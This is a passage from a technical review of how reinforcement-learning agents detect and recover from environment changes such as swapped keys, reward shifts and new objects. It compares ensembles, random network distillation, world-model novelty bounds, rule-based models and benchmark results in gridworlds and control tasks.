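Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested other kinds of change in three standard tasks outside gridworlds: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Pendulum, where it controls a swinging pendulum; and the video game Pong, which it plays from images. In the first two, they changed physical quantities such as gravity, mass and length. In Pong, they added noise or blur to the images or made them more pixelated. The physical changes alter the consequences of the agent's actions, and the image changes alter only what it observes, so this benchmark does not include new objects either.

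They compared an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout and with DropConnect, a variant that switches off weights instead of units. On CartPole with a pole four times the training length, the best AUROC in five trials was 0.993 for the ensemble and 0.987 for DropConnect. The averages, 0.883 and 0.880, are a better guide to what a user could expect from a single trained agent. Dropout's best score on CartPole was 0.780.

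On Pendulum, the order was reversed, with dropout reaching 0.727 and the ensemble only 0.619 at best, little better than guessing. On Pong, the ensemble did well on blurred images (0.910, against 0.707 for DropConnect), but the two methods were almost equal on the heaviest noise. The Pendulum agent used a different learning algorithm from the other two agents. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suspect this affected the scores, but say more experiments are needed to confirm it. They ran the detectors only on versions of each task where the trained agent failed, so the results don't cover changes the agent could cope with.

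An ensemble can detect a longer pole in CartPole even though the agent's input does not include the pole's length. The input contains only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The ensemble probably detects the change because the longer pole moves differently and soon reaches combinations of angle and speed that were rare in training, and the networks disagree about these.

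Many changed consequences in a gridworld don't lead the agent into unfamiliar states. When the yellow key stops opening the door, the agent is at a closed door with the key in hand, a state it met in every training episode. The networks in the ensemble give similar estimates of that state's value, and unless they learn further, they will still do so after a hundred failed attempts. A detector that compares expected and actual outcomes would have evidence of the change after the first attempt. The ensemble misses a reward shift in the same way.

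### The spread of possible returns

In distributional reinforcement learning, the network learns the distribution of returns that might follow an action instead of a single value, for example by estimating several percentiles. Osband and colleagues point out that the spread of this distribution reflects chance in the environment. For a fair coin, it stays wide however many tosses the network has learned from. A researcher might still use the spread as a sign that the agent has met something unfamiliar, because it is easy to mistake for epistemic uncertainty.

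Uncertainty and unfamiliarity might be easier to connect in an environment without chance. An agent that has learned a deterministic task well should predict a narrow range of returns, so a wider range could indicate unfamiliar conditions. In a bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) tested this on CartPole with a single trained agent. Stan varied only the length of the pole and measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted returns over the second half of each episode.

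The gap averaged 0.185 at the training pole length of 0.5 and hardly changed at 0.45 and 0.55. It jumped to 2.18 at a length of 1 and reached 2.64 at 2, then fell to 1.45 at 10 and 1.03 at 20. The alarm still went off at all of these longer lengths, but the gap for a pole forty times the training length was less than half the gap for one four times the training length. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change. The alarm also went off for a pole of length 0.1, which the agent balanced for the full 500 steps.

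This is a changed consequence in a deterministic task, and the method would be harder to use on the many gridworlds that involve chance. The cell that freezes the agent half the time would produce a wide range of returns even on a familiar board. A threshold would have to be set above that spread, so it might miss a new object that affects the predictions less.

### Gaps in the training data

Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity with only one trained network. The researcher fixes a target network with random weights and trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the training data. The predictor's error serves as the measure because it should be small on familiar inputs and larger on unfamiliar ones.

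Random network distillation (RND) is similar to random priors. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes it as a fixed random prior plus a learned corrector, with novelty measured by what the corrector leaves uncorrected. The paper studies exploration, where an agent seeks out unfamiliar states to learn from them, and does not test alarms. But the comparison helps explain the error on the input that was always zero in training. The predictor's weight on that input gets no training signal, and the target's weight is fixed. If both weights were initialized with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared error for the new object averages 0.02. Weight decay on the predictor can halve this average but cannot remove it, because the target's weight does not decay.

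RND does have an important limitation. It measures how unfamiliar the current input is and takes no account of what comes later. An agent may stand in a perfectly familiar place and be about to follow a plan that leads somewhere it has no data on. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, propose a method for that case, called UVU. Like RND, it has a fixed random target g and a trained network u, but u learns from an artificial reward:

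r = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

This reward is chosen so that g is its exact value function. Ordinary value learning can bring u back to g where the data cover everything the agent's policy would do. If the policy would take an action missing from the data, the updates can't pass the correction back, and u stays wrong for all the earlier states that lead to that action. The error therefore signals the untried action several steps in advance. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions.

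The experiment used a MiniGrid board with four doors of different colours. The agent learned only from a fixed set of recorded episodes in which an expert systematically failed at some tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. At the start of each test episode, the agent could reject some of the door colours and then had to go to one of the remaining doors. An agent that estimates its uncertainty well should reject the doors that the recordings covered poorly. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest boards.

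| How the agent chose what to reject | Boards up to size 5 | Boards up to size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 with random priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 with random priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 with random priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Plain RND did worse than rejecting doors at random. Almost all the boards and tasks appeared in the recordings, so a measure of immediate novelty had little to detect in the starting positions. Adding a prior to RND improved its results greatly. A large ensemble clearly beat a small one, but on the biggest boards even an ensemble of 35 networks did slightly worse than the single UVU model.

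These are some of the best recent results for value uncertainty on a gridworld, and they concern gaps in the training data. The objects, rules and rewards stayed the same. The early warning also depends on the gap being present during training, because that is when the uncertainty spreads back to earlier states. An object that appears only after training has not caused that spread, so a trained network can react to it only through its current input, and the questions about planes and weights apply again.

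### Unfamiliar objects

There is little direct evidence on whether an agent's uncertainty rises when it meets a new type of object. None of these experiments includes one, and published gridworld tests that do are hard to find for ensembles, RND or distributional value learning. Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the uncertainty estimates and the theory behind them but has not filled this gap.

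In their review of earlier work, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe what may be the nearest case, a system for avoiding moving obstacles. It used dropout and bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty of its collision predictions. The system handled novel obstacles better than one without uncertainty estimates, but its uncertainty did not rise much in the novel situations. Its input gave an obstacle's position and velocity but not its kind, so the system could detect an unfamiliar kind only if it moved unusually.

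Tests with other strange inputs give conflicting results. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports tests in which pure noise replaced the agent's observations. Ensembles and dropout detected the noise poorly, even though noise is about as far from the training data as an input can be. Deep kernel learning and PostNet detected it very well. Both methods use the network's learned features to estimate how close an input is to the training data.

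For image classifiers, the ranking was almost the opposite. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on photographs and textures unlike those in the training set. Ensembles clearly outperformed a single network, and PostNet was among the worst. So the best method on one kind of unfamiliar input can be among the worst on another, and neither ranking can be assumed to hold for an unfamiliar tile in a small gridworld.

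The quantity the alarm measures could matter as much as the method. Hofman and colleagues (2025) examine a measure of disagreement for classifiers that is zero whenever the networks rank the same answer first, however much their confidence differs. An agent's alarm could miss disagreement in the same way. If four networks value a route with a strange tile at 9, 3, 6 and 4, and all value the detour at 2, they agree on the action but differ widely on its value. A vote on the best action would miss this difference, which variance would detect. However, the alarm in the 2020 gridworld study uses only the variance for the chosen action, so it would miss an object that affects only the alternatives.

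A direct test would not be difficult to build. A researcher could reserve an input plane for the new object, train ensembles with and without priors and weight decay, and then place the object on otherwise familiar boards. The test would also need a control with a familiar object, such as a wall, in the same cell. If the alarm goes off equally often for the wall, it is probably responding to the new layout, and the result is not evidence that the agent can recognise a new type of object.

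## Can a learned model of the environment detect the change?

An ensemble of value networks misses the swapped key because the agent is still in a familiar state when the door fails to open. A world model can detect this kind of change because it learns to predict what the agent will observe after an action, and that prediction can be checked against the outcome.

### Prediction error

At each step, the model takes the current observation o and the chosen action a and predicts the next observation. The agent acts, and a detector compares the prediction with what arrives. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. When the model gives probabilities, a natural measure of the difference is surprise:

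surprise = −ln p(o′ | o, a)

If a trained model gives a probability of 0.999 that the yellow key opens the door and 0.001 that the door stays shut, the surprise is about 0.001 when the door opens and 6.9 when it stays shut. But the frames before and after a failed attempt both show an agent with a key at a closed door. A detector that scores one frame at a time would miss the failure, because only the combination of frame, action and next frame is abnormal.

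Randomness in the environment interferes less with this method than with the spread of predicted returns. If the model has learned that a cell freezes the agent half the time, the surprise is 0.69 whether or not the agent freezes. With a threshold of 3, the cell would not be flagged but the door still would be.

A learned model usually detects a change only after the agent interacts with the altered object. If a key now works differently, the model still predicts every observation correctly until the agent tries the key. A new object type can be detected sooner. If lava appears on a board that never had any, the model predicts floor, and its prediction error can rise as soon as the lava comes into view. That error reflects only how the lava looks, so the agent still has no data on what the lava does.

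A planner can also check for unfamiliar states before it acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) scores the novelty of every state that a world model predicts and penalizes plans that pass through high-scoring states. This helps when a plan leads away from the training data, but it can't help with the key, because the old model still predicts an open door, which is familiar.

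### A bound in place of a threshold

Choosing a threshold takes some idea of how large the coming changes will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid the choice by letting the model supply its own limit. Their main experiments use DreamerV2, an agent that compresses each image into a short code and trains its policy inside its own predictions. At each step, their method obtains four probability distributions over the code:

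- P_full uses both the agent's history and the current image.
- P_history uses the history alone, so it is the model's forecast before the image arrives.
- P_image uses the image alone.
- P_blank uses neither.

The novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full distribution and the forecast. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero when they match and grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. The detector raises an alarm whenever this inequality fails:

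KL(P_full ‖ P_history) ≤ KL(P_full ‖ P_blank) − KL(P_full ‖ P_image)

The right-hand side measures how much the image alone improves on a blank guess. If the image makes the guess worse, that side is negative. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the alarm always goes off in this case.

In a simplified example with only two codes, "open" and "shut", the agent has just used the key. The forecast assigns "open" a probability of 0.95, and the blank guess assigns each code 0.5. If the door opens, the full distribution might assign "open" 0.99, and the distribution based on the image alone might assign it 0.9. The novelty score is then 0.02, below the limit of 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57, so there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, these two distributions assign the same probabilities to "shut" instead, and the limit is still 0.57. But the forecast assigned "shut" only 0.05, so the score rises to 2.91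 and triggers the alarm.

Early in training, the model predicts so poorly that the method flags everything as novel. The method becomes usable once the model has learned to predict from history. Even then, Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation and not a strict guarantee, because KL divergence is not a true distance and the inequality may fail even when the environment has not changed.

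### Lava, broken doors and flipped controls

The MiniGrid tests start from a 6-by-6 board with a key and a door. Zollicoffer and colleagues train the agent, freeze it, and run it for 300 episodes on each altered board. They test their bound against two other detectors. PP-MARE, their own simpler variant, compares the image the model forecasts with the image it reconstructs after receiving the real one, and needs a tuned threshold. RIQN, an earlier method by Danesh and Fern, uses an ensemble that predicts each feature of the observation and adds up the errors over time. The table gives AUROC for each detector's novelty scores.

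| Change | Kind of change | KL score | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava appears around the goal | New object type | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| The door no longer opens | Changed consequence | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| Empty space replaces the door | Familiar object removed | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.600 |
| The agent teleports at random before acting | Changed action effects | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
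| Movement commands work in reverse | Changed action effects | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.890 |

The KL score did worst on lava, the only new object type, where both alternatives did slightly better. This may be because lava enters the model's history as soon as the agent sees it, which would make later frames less surprising even though the test still counts them as novel. Image reconstruction error overlapped so much between ordinary and lava boards that apparently no threshold could have separated them.

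Detection delay is the number of steps between the moment a change first becomes observable and the alarm. For the lava, missing-door, teleport and reversed-command tests, the bound's average delay was 0.12 steps or less. RIQN took 6.29 steps to detect teleporting and 2.34 to detect reversed commands. It was quicker than the bound on lava, but its false-positive rate on the unchanged board was 52%, and an alarm that goes off that often will sometimes closely follow a change by chance. The false-positive rate was 3% for PP-MARE and at most 1% for the bound. Even a 1% rate, if it applied independently to every step, would produce a false alarm in about 39% of 50-step episodes.

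These delays exclude the time the agent takes to reach the altered object. For the broken door, the delay starts when the agent first tries to open it. An agent might walk past the door for a thousand episodes and still have a delay of zero if the change is detected on that first attempt.

Delays were also much longer in some tests outside gridworlds. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled one of the player's arms in an Atari boxing game, the bound raised an alarm an average of 52.6 steps after the agent first tried to use the arm.

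In another test, they disabled the goal, so the agent kept moving after reaching it. In training, the agent had always crossed the board from left to right and had hardly ever looked back through the door. The detector often flagged the view back through the door instead of the fake goal, and its accuracy was 0.49. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after the agent trained from both sides of the door. A world model learns from what its agent does, so a detector can flag part of the board as new even though it was always there.

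### Rules in place of a network

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which replaces the neural world model with a list of learned rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and an effect. One rule might be that if an agent holding the yellow key stands in front of a locked door and issues the unlock command, the door unlocks.

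Each rule's conditions are ranges of values, such as a span of columns on the board. When a new observation has the same action and effect as an existing rule but lies outside its range, the program widens the range. When an observation lies inside the range but has a different effect, the program splits the range and writes a new rule for the exception. On an empty MiniGrid board, the rules predicted single steps almost perfectly after about 2,000 training steps.

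Once the agent performs well, the program stops learning and starts monitoring for changes. It resumes learning if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state keep failing on repeated visits. After the key swap, the program replaces the old unlocking rule with one in which the yellow key has no effect. Unlike a KL score, a failed rule shows which object and action are involved.

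WorldCloner is clear partly because MiniGrid provides symbolic input, so the program never has to recognise objects in an image. It defines a violation as possible only if some rule's conditions apply, so a state that no rule covers would not count as one. This could be a weakness with new object types.

Balloch and colleagues tested three changed consequences and measured how quickly agents recovered, not how accurately they detected the change. After the key swap, WorldCloner took about 980,000 steps to regain its performance, compared with 2.25 million for plain PPO and 530,000 for DreamerV2. WorldCloner can correct a rule after a single failed attempt, but the agent still has to learn what to do instead.

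The need for contact with the changed object was clearest when deadly lava became safe. WorldCloner and PPO both took more than 25,000 steps to react, and DreamerV2 did not find the new shortcut in 2.5 million steps. DreamerV2's policy learned only from its world model's predictions, in which lava was still deadly. The agent therefore kept to its old route and never collected the data that would have corrected the model.

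Agents built on large language models now face similar tests. In *EvoBelief* (2026), the key that opens a MiniGrid door changes without warning from blue to green after 20 of 40 episodes. A red key matches the door's color but doesn't open it. The agent spends its early episodes testing rules it is unsure of, then makes short plans using the rules those tests support. It solved most episodes both before and after the switch. An agent with a frozen world model rarely solved the two harder versions, but those versions also had unusual rules from the start (in one, the agent can lift a box only with the door shut and its hands empty), so its failures can't be attributed to the switch alone.

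### What a detection guarantee assumes

A low false-alarm rate in a few experiments does not guarantee a low rate in others. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee for a detector that catches a chosen share of unfamiliar transitions. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it, using the previous state as a label. These networks should make larger errors on transitions that were rare in training.

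To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues run the trained agent in the training environment, collect the reconstruction errors and sort them from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm only if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold. They state that this gives a detection rate of 1 − δ.

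With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 stored errors, the threshold is the 50th smallest error. A single network's error would then exceed it on about 95% of ordinary transitions. If unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones, the network will flag at least 95% of them too. This could provide a guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about changes that nobody has observed yet. The guarantee fails if a network happens to reconstruct an unfamiliar transition well.

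Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they reduce false positives by requiring all five networks to agree. This also makes real detections less likely. If each network had a 95% detection rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 77% (0.95⁵). The errors are probably correlated, so the actual drop may be smaller.

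The method also needs many stored errors that are representative of training. It assumes that the agent recognises the same states and actions after the change, which may not hold when a new object type appears. It also assumes that the reward attached to each state stays the same, which is false after a reward shift. Each network models the possible next states with a bell curve, which is a poor fit for a gridworld cell that either freezes the agent or doesn't.

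None of the experiments used a gridworld. Across four physical control tasks, the overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the method scored 0.714 for changes to physical parameters such as gravity and wind, while the value-uncertainty detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues scored 0.583. This fits the argument that predicting transitions is a better way to detect changed consequences than measuring disagreement over values.

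Detecting the change may not always require a learned model. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics for each stretch of recent observations: their average, and the similarity of the latest observation to the earlier ones. It reports accuracy about five percentage points above strong baselines, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. A detector like this might also detect the swapped key, because an agent stuck at a door produces an unusually long run of identical frames.

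### Which anomalies stay hard

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly, also on LunarLander rather than a grid. The agent receives eight numbers describing the lander's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the anomaly begins at step 166.

Some detectors' scores rise naturally towards the end of an episode, so comparing late steps with early ones can look like successful detection. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.812 this way on episodes with no anomaly. For their main results, Mittag and colleagues therefore compared anomalous steps with normal steps from the same point in an episode, which cut that detector's average from 0.901 to 0.539.

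The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) predicts the next state with an ensemble and scores the error of its closest prediction. The "time series" detector summarises recent observations statistically, and the "density" detector estimates how common a state was in normal episodes. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

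| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time series | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time series | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time series | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
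| Movement scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Observations arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Detecting corrupted sensors is nearly a solved problem on this task. Late observations are much harder to detect because each one is a real state of the lander and follows correctly from the one before, so the only sign of the delay is that the recorded action doesn't match the transition.

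The main-engine anomaly most resembles the swapped key, since a familiar action has a new effect and everything else behaves normally. Part of its difficulty may come from the scoring, which counts every step after the onset as anomalous, even when the engine is off. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and guessed on the rest would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. PEDM also detected the larger change better, scoring 0.927 when all movement was 120% larger than normal and 0.608 when it was 15% larger. A door that fails to open is an all-or-nothing change, so it should be easier to detect than a small change in thrust.

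A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm late. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 271.9 steps. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given any normal transition in a validation set, and most anomalous scores stayed below that even when they were higher than normal scores at the same time step. The time-series detector had an average AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of only 49.2 steps. When all movement was scaled up, its AUROC was almost as high as PEDM's, and it raised the alarm after 26.9 steps, compared with 297.3 for PEDM.

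Lowering the detection threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but produces more false alarms. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) builds this trade-off into a task in which one rule of the environment changes without notice. The agent has to report the change as soon as it detects it, but loses points for reporting too early.

The threshold is harder to set when the agent keeps learning, because learning also changes its prediction error. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) compares each error with a moving average of recent ones, so that only an abrupt rise triggers the alarm. In three runs with a simulated walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarms. The detector checked the error only once every 100 frames, so the delay was about two to ten checks.

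All of this evidence comes from a few simulated bodies, and Mittag and colleagues used only one environment and one trained agent. None of their nine anomalies adds an object or changes a reward, so the benchmark does not show how well current detectors handle a new object type.

### Dangerous, harmless or useful

An alarm means that a prediction failed, whether the change helps or harms the agent. Suppose a model gives a 99% probability that lava will kill the agent, and the agent survives. The surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The surprise is the same if the model gives a 99% probability that lava is safe and the agent dies.

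In Atari tests by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the KL score detected changes whether they were harmless, dangerous or helpful to the player. In a game where the player crosses a busy road, one test painted all the cars black, which made them no more dangerous. Another made the cars invisible, though they could still hit the player. The KL score reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in both tests, with almost no delay. It did equally well in a submarine game when the player was given unlimited oxygen, which can only help.

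Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent could halt after an alarm and wait for an operator, or try to adapt by itself. Halting is sensible for invisible cars but wastes time for black ones, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. To choose, the agent would need to estimate how the change affects its future reward. It can't rely on its old value function for this, because it learned those values under the old rules.

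A learned model also detects some changes too late. When safe lava becomes deadly, the first failed prediction is the agent's death, and because WorldCloner's rule requires two consecutive failures, the agent would have to die twice before the change was detected. A detector that compares only observations would miss other changes entirely, such as a drop in the goal's reward from 10 to 4, because every observation would still match the model's prediction.

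## How do agents detect a changed reward and recover from changes?

Lowering the goal's reward from 10 to 4 changes only the reward factor, p(r | s, a, s′), in Wibowo and colleagues' five-factor scheme. An agent that keeps its old policy therefore encounters states, observations and transitions as often as it did in training. Any uncertainty score that depends only on these has the same distribution before and after the change, so its expected AUROC is 0.5. A larger ensemble or a better world model cannot raise the AUROC, because the score can change only after the agent receives reward feedback.

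### Detecting the change from payments

Suppose a tile has always given an average reward of +1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the agent has learned both numbers. The average then switches to −1, which is four standard deviations lower. An alarm set at three standard deviations below the learned average goes off for any reward below −0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, this alarm detects the switch at the first contact about 84% of the time and gives a false alarm about once in 740 contacts.

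A switch to +0.8 is much harder to detect, because a payment of 0.8 is quite ordinary for a tile that averages 1. The same alarm would take about 215 contacts on average. A cumulative sum is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

S ← max(0, S + (1 − r) − 0.1)

Here r is the latest reward and 1 − r is its shortfall. The slack of 0.1 pulls S back towards zero while the tile's average reward is still 1. The alarm goes off when S reaches 2.5. After the switch, the average shortfall is 0.2, so S grows by about 0.1 per contact and would take about 25 contacts to reach the threshold based on average drift alone. A standard approximation that also accounts for noise and the floor at zero gives a shorter expected delay of about 19 contacts.

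With these settings, the cumulative sum also gives a false alarm about once every 100 contacts. A threshold of 5 would reduce that to about once every 1,000 but increase the detection delay to about 43 contacts. Detecting a rise to +1.2 would require a second sum with the signs reversed.

These delays are measured in contacts with the tile. An agent that crosses the tile once per episode takes about 19 episodes to detect the change, and an agent whose route avoids the tile gets no evidence of it. Some agents receive no reward after deployment because the code that calculated it was part of the training environment. These agents cannot detect the change from reward at any threshold.

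An agent that keeps learning already computes a similar signal, because the error in the Q-learning rule includes the latest reward. On the illustrative four-step route, the learned values are 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the goal's reward drops from 10 to 4, the error on the agent's next trip is zero for the first three steps and −6 for the last. Even with a learning rate of 1, the correction moves back only one step per episode, so the agent sets out for the goal using the old estimate until the fourth episode corrects the value of its first step.

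Wibowo and colleagues describe a cruder test for cases where nobody knows whether or when something changed. It compares average performance in windows before and after a candidate moment, and flags a drop of at least a chosen size. They point out that a drop doesn't prove the environment changed or identify what changed.

### The value of being told

Telling an agent about a change helps most when the agent gives a lot of weight to old experience. Suppose the agent estimates the tile's reward as the average of all the rewards it has received there. After 1,000 rewards around +1 and 25 around −1, the estimate is still about 0.95. If someone tells the agent when the switch happened, it can discard the first 1,000 rewards and average the last 25, which gives about −1 with a standard error of 0.1.

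An agent with a constant learning rate gradually forgets old rewards, even without a signal that they have changed. With a rate of 0.1, its reward estimate drops below zero after about 7 contacts on average, and with a rate of 0.01, after about 69. Such a signal would let the agent raise its learning rate temporarily.

The benefit can be larger for DQN, which trains on random samples from a store of past transitions. Suppose the store holds 100,000 transitions, and the goal's reward fell from 10 to 4 a thousand steps ago. About 1% of the stored visits to the goal then carry the new reward, so the best-fitting estimate of the reward is 9.94. The agent keeps training on outdated rewards until the old transitions leave the store. If it detected that only the reward had changed, it could keep its stored transitions and correct their rewards, because the record of which action leads where is still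 accurate. If it detected a change but couldn't identify what had changed, it might have to empty the store and lose that record.

An agent that gets no warning of a change can still favour recent experience when it trains. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis Balloch submitted in December 2024, builds on a method called Curious Replay, which picks a stored transition more often if the agent has rarely trained on it or predicts it poorly. Balloch's version draws 80% of the samples this way and 20% at random, then trains the critic on the transitions with large value errors and the policy on those with small ones. After the thigh of a simulated walking robot became shorter, an agent using Balloch's version adapted about 1.5 times as fast as one that sampled at random, and about as fast as one using Curious Replay alone. Because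 this test changed the physics, the gain may be different when the reward changes.

Some changes are temporary. Wibowo and colleagues mention context Q-learning, a 2020 method by Padakandla and colleagues that learns a separate policy for each set of rewards and transition rules. When an earlier set returns, the agent can reuse the matching policy, but only if it detects the switch or is told about it.

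### Five shifts at episode 250

Wibowo and colleagues (2026) tested DQN, A2C and PPO on each of the five kinds of shift, always on the same board of 30 by 30 cells with ten fixed obstacles and one target. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it sees only a square window around itself, with separate planes for walls, obstacles and the target. Each run lasts 400 episodes. The shift comes after episode 250, and the agent keeps learning afterward.

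The reward shift changes the size of three rewards and penalties but not their signs. The penalty for each move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, while the penalty for hitting an obstacle and the reward for reaching the target both drop from 10 to 1. In the other four tests, the agent starts from the right side of the board instead of the bottom, the obstacles move one cell per step, the agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions, or the software rounds the numbers the agent uses to choose actions. The obstacle test counts as a changed consequence, and none of the five tests adds a new object type.

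Wibowo and colleagues measured success rates, which are a better measure than the return when the reward changes. An agent that reaches the target in 30 moves gets a return of 9.997 before the shift and −2 after it, even though it behaves the same way. A plot of the return would therefore show a drop that learning could not reverse.

The table gives the average success rate over five runs. The first figure in each pair is the lowest rate after the change, and the second is the rate at episode 400.

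| Change at episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Rewards | 46%, then 68% | 53%, then 61% | 50%, then 62% |
| Starting side | 29%, then 48% | 58%, then 81% | 33%, then 62% |
| Obstacles start to move | 66%, then 91% | 41%, then 44% | 29%, then 40% |
| View shifts by one cell | 17%, then 61% | 33%, then 65% | 54%, then 90% |
| Rounded action scores | 72%, then 77% | 76%, then 78% | 75%, then 83% |

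The reward shift ranked in the middle of the five changes by average success after the change for all three algorithms, but recovery from it was weak. DQN regained 23 percentage points, PPO 12 and A2C only 8. DQN regained 44 points after the shifted view, although that change had cut its success rate much further, to 17%.

The agents were also still improving at episode 250, so comparing their later performance with their earlier level understates the damage. Over all 400 episodes, DQN succeeded 59.4% of the time with the reward shift and 68.7% without any shift. The first 250 episodes were the same in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from the last 150, where the reward shift lowered DQN's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

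In the first episode after the reward shift, the success rate did not change for DQN, fell by 0.4 percentage points for A2C and rose by 0.4 for PPO. The success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most 2 points. When DQN's starting side changed, its success rate fell by the full 2 points, so the new episode lowered the average in all five runs. The small changes after the reward shift are expected, because a policy cannot respond to new rewards until it has learned from them.

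The decline came later, when the agents learned from the new rewards. Wibowo and colleagues do not test the cause, but the algorithms suggest two explanations. DQN may have kept training on stored transitions with the old rewards. In A2C and PPO, updates depend on an action's advantage, which is the return it led to minus the critic's estimate. Just after the shift, a move onto the target gives a reward of 1, but the critic's estimate is still about 10. The advantage is therefore about −9, and the update makes the move less likely even though it is still the right one.

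According to *Efficient Adaptation*, a change of reward can leave a world model nearly intact, because the board still works the same way, but the critic suddenly makes very large errors. The resulting updates can overshoot and erase useful knowledge. Balloch limits the size of these updates with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. For an error of 9, half the squared error has a gradient of 9, while the Huber loss has a gradient of 1.

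The new rewards may also have made the target less worth reaching. If standing still carries the same penalty as moving, the agent should still head for the target. If standing still carries no penalty, an agent more than ten moves away gets a higher total reward by staying where it is, because the penalties for moving add up to more than the target's reward. Staying there would be counted as a failure in the success rate.

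Wibowo and colleagues also report recovery time, the number of episodes until the success rate reaches 90%. A2C and PPO were below 90% before anything changed, so many of their runs had to do better than before to count as recovered. A run that needs no recovery scores 0, and a run that never recovers scores 150. After the reward shift, DQN and PPO both averaged exactly 90 episodes. Three runs scoring 150 and two scoring 0 would give that average, so it may combine two very different outcomes. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only five runs and they varied widely.

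### Measures of recovery

Balloch and colleagues leave reward changes to future work because they consider them closer to lifelong and multitask learning. The thesis also keeps the goal's reward fixed, so its results concern changed objects and actions and do not include a true reward shift. It uses these measures:

- Resilience: the agent's best performance before the change minus its performance afterwards without further learning. Despite the name, a higher number is worse.
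- One-shot adaptive performance: how well the agent does after one episode on the changed board.
- Adaptive efficiency: the number of steps until the agent reaches 95% of its final level. Fewer steps are better.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance: the final level itself.
- Transfer area under the curve: the average of the agent's final performance before the change and its mean performance while it recovers.

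Adaptive efficiency can be misleading on its own. An agent that settles at 0.4 only has to reach 0.38 to count as recovered, so it may appear to recover faster than an agent that climbs back to 0.97.

### Recovering from changed keys and lava

Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that add an exploration method. One of them, NoisyNets, adds random noise to the network's weights. Three others give the agent a bonus: RE3 for visiting varied states, RND (random network distillation) where its prediction error is large, and ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) where it poorly predicts the effects of the agent's own actions.

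The key swap is described earlier, and in the lava test, safe lava becomes deadly. Balloch also trained agents from scratch on the maze with deadly lava, as the first stage of the opposite test. Comparing them with agents that first trained on safe lava can show whether the earlier experience helped. Step counts are in millions and include only runs that learned the task.

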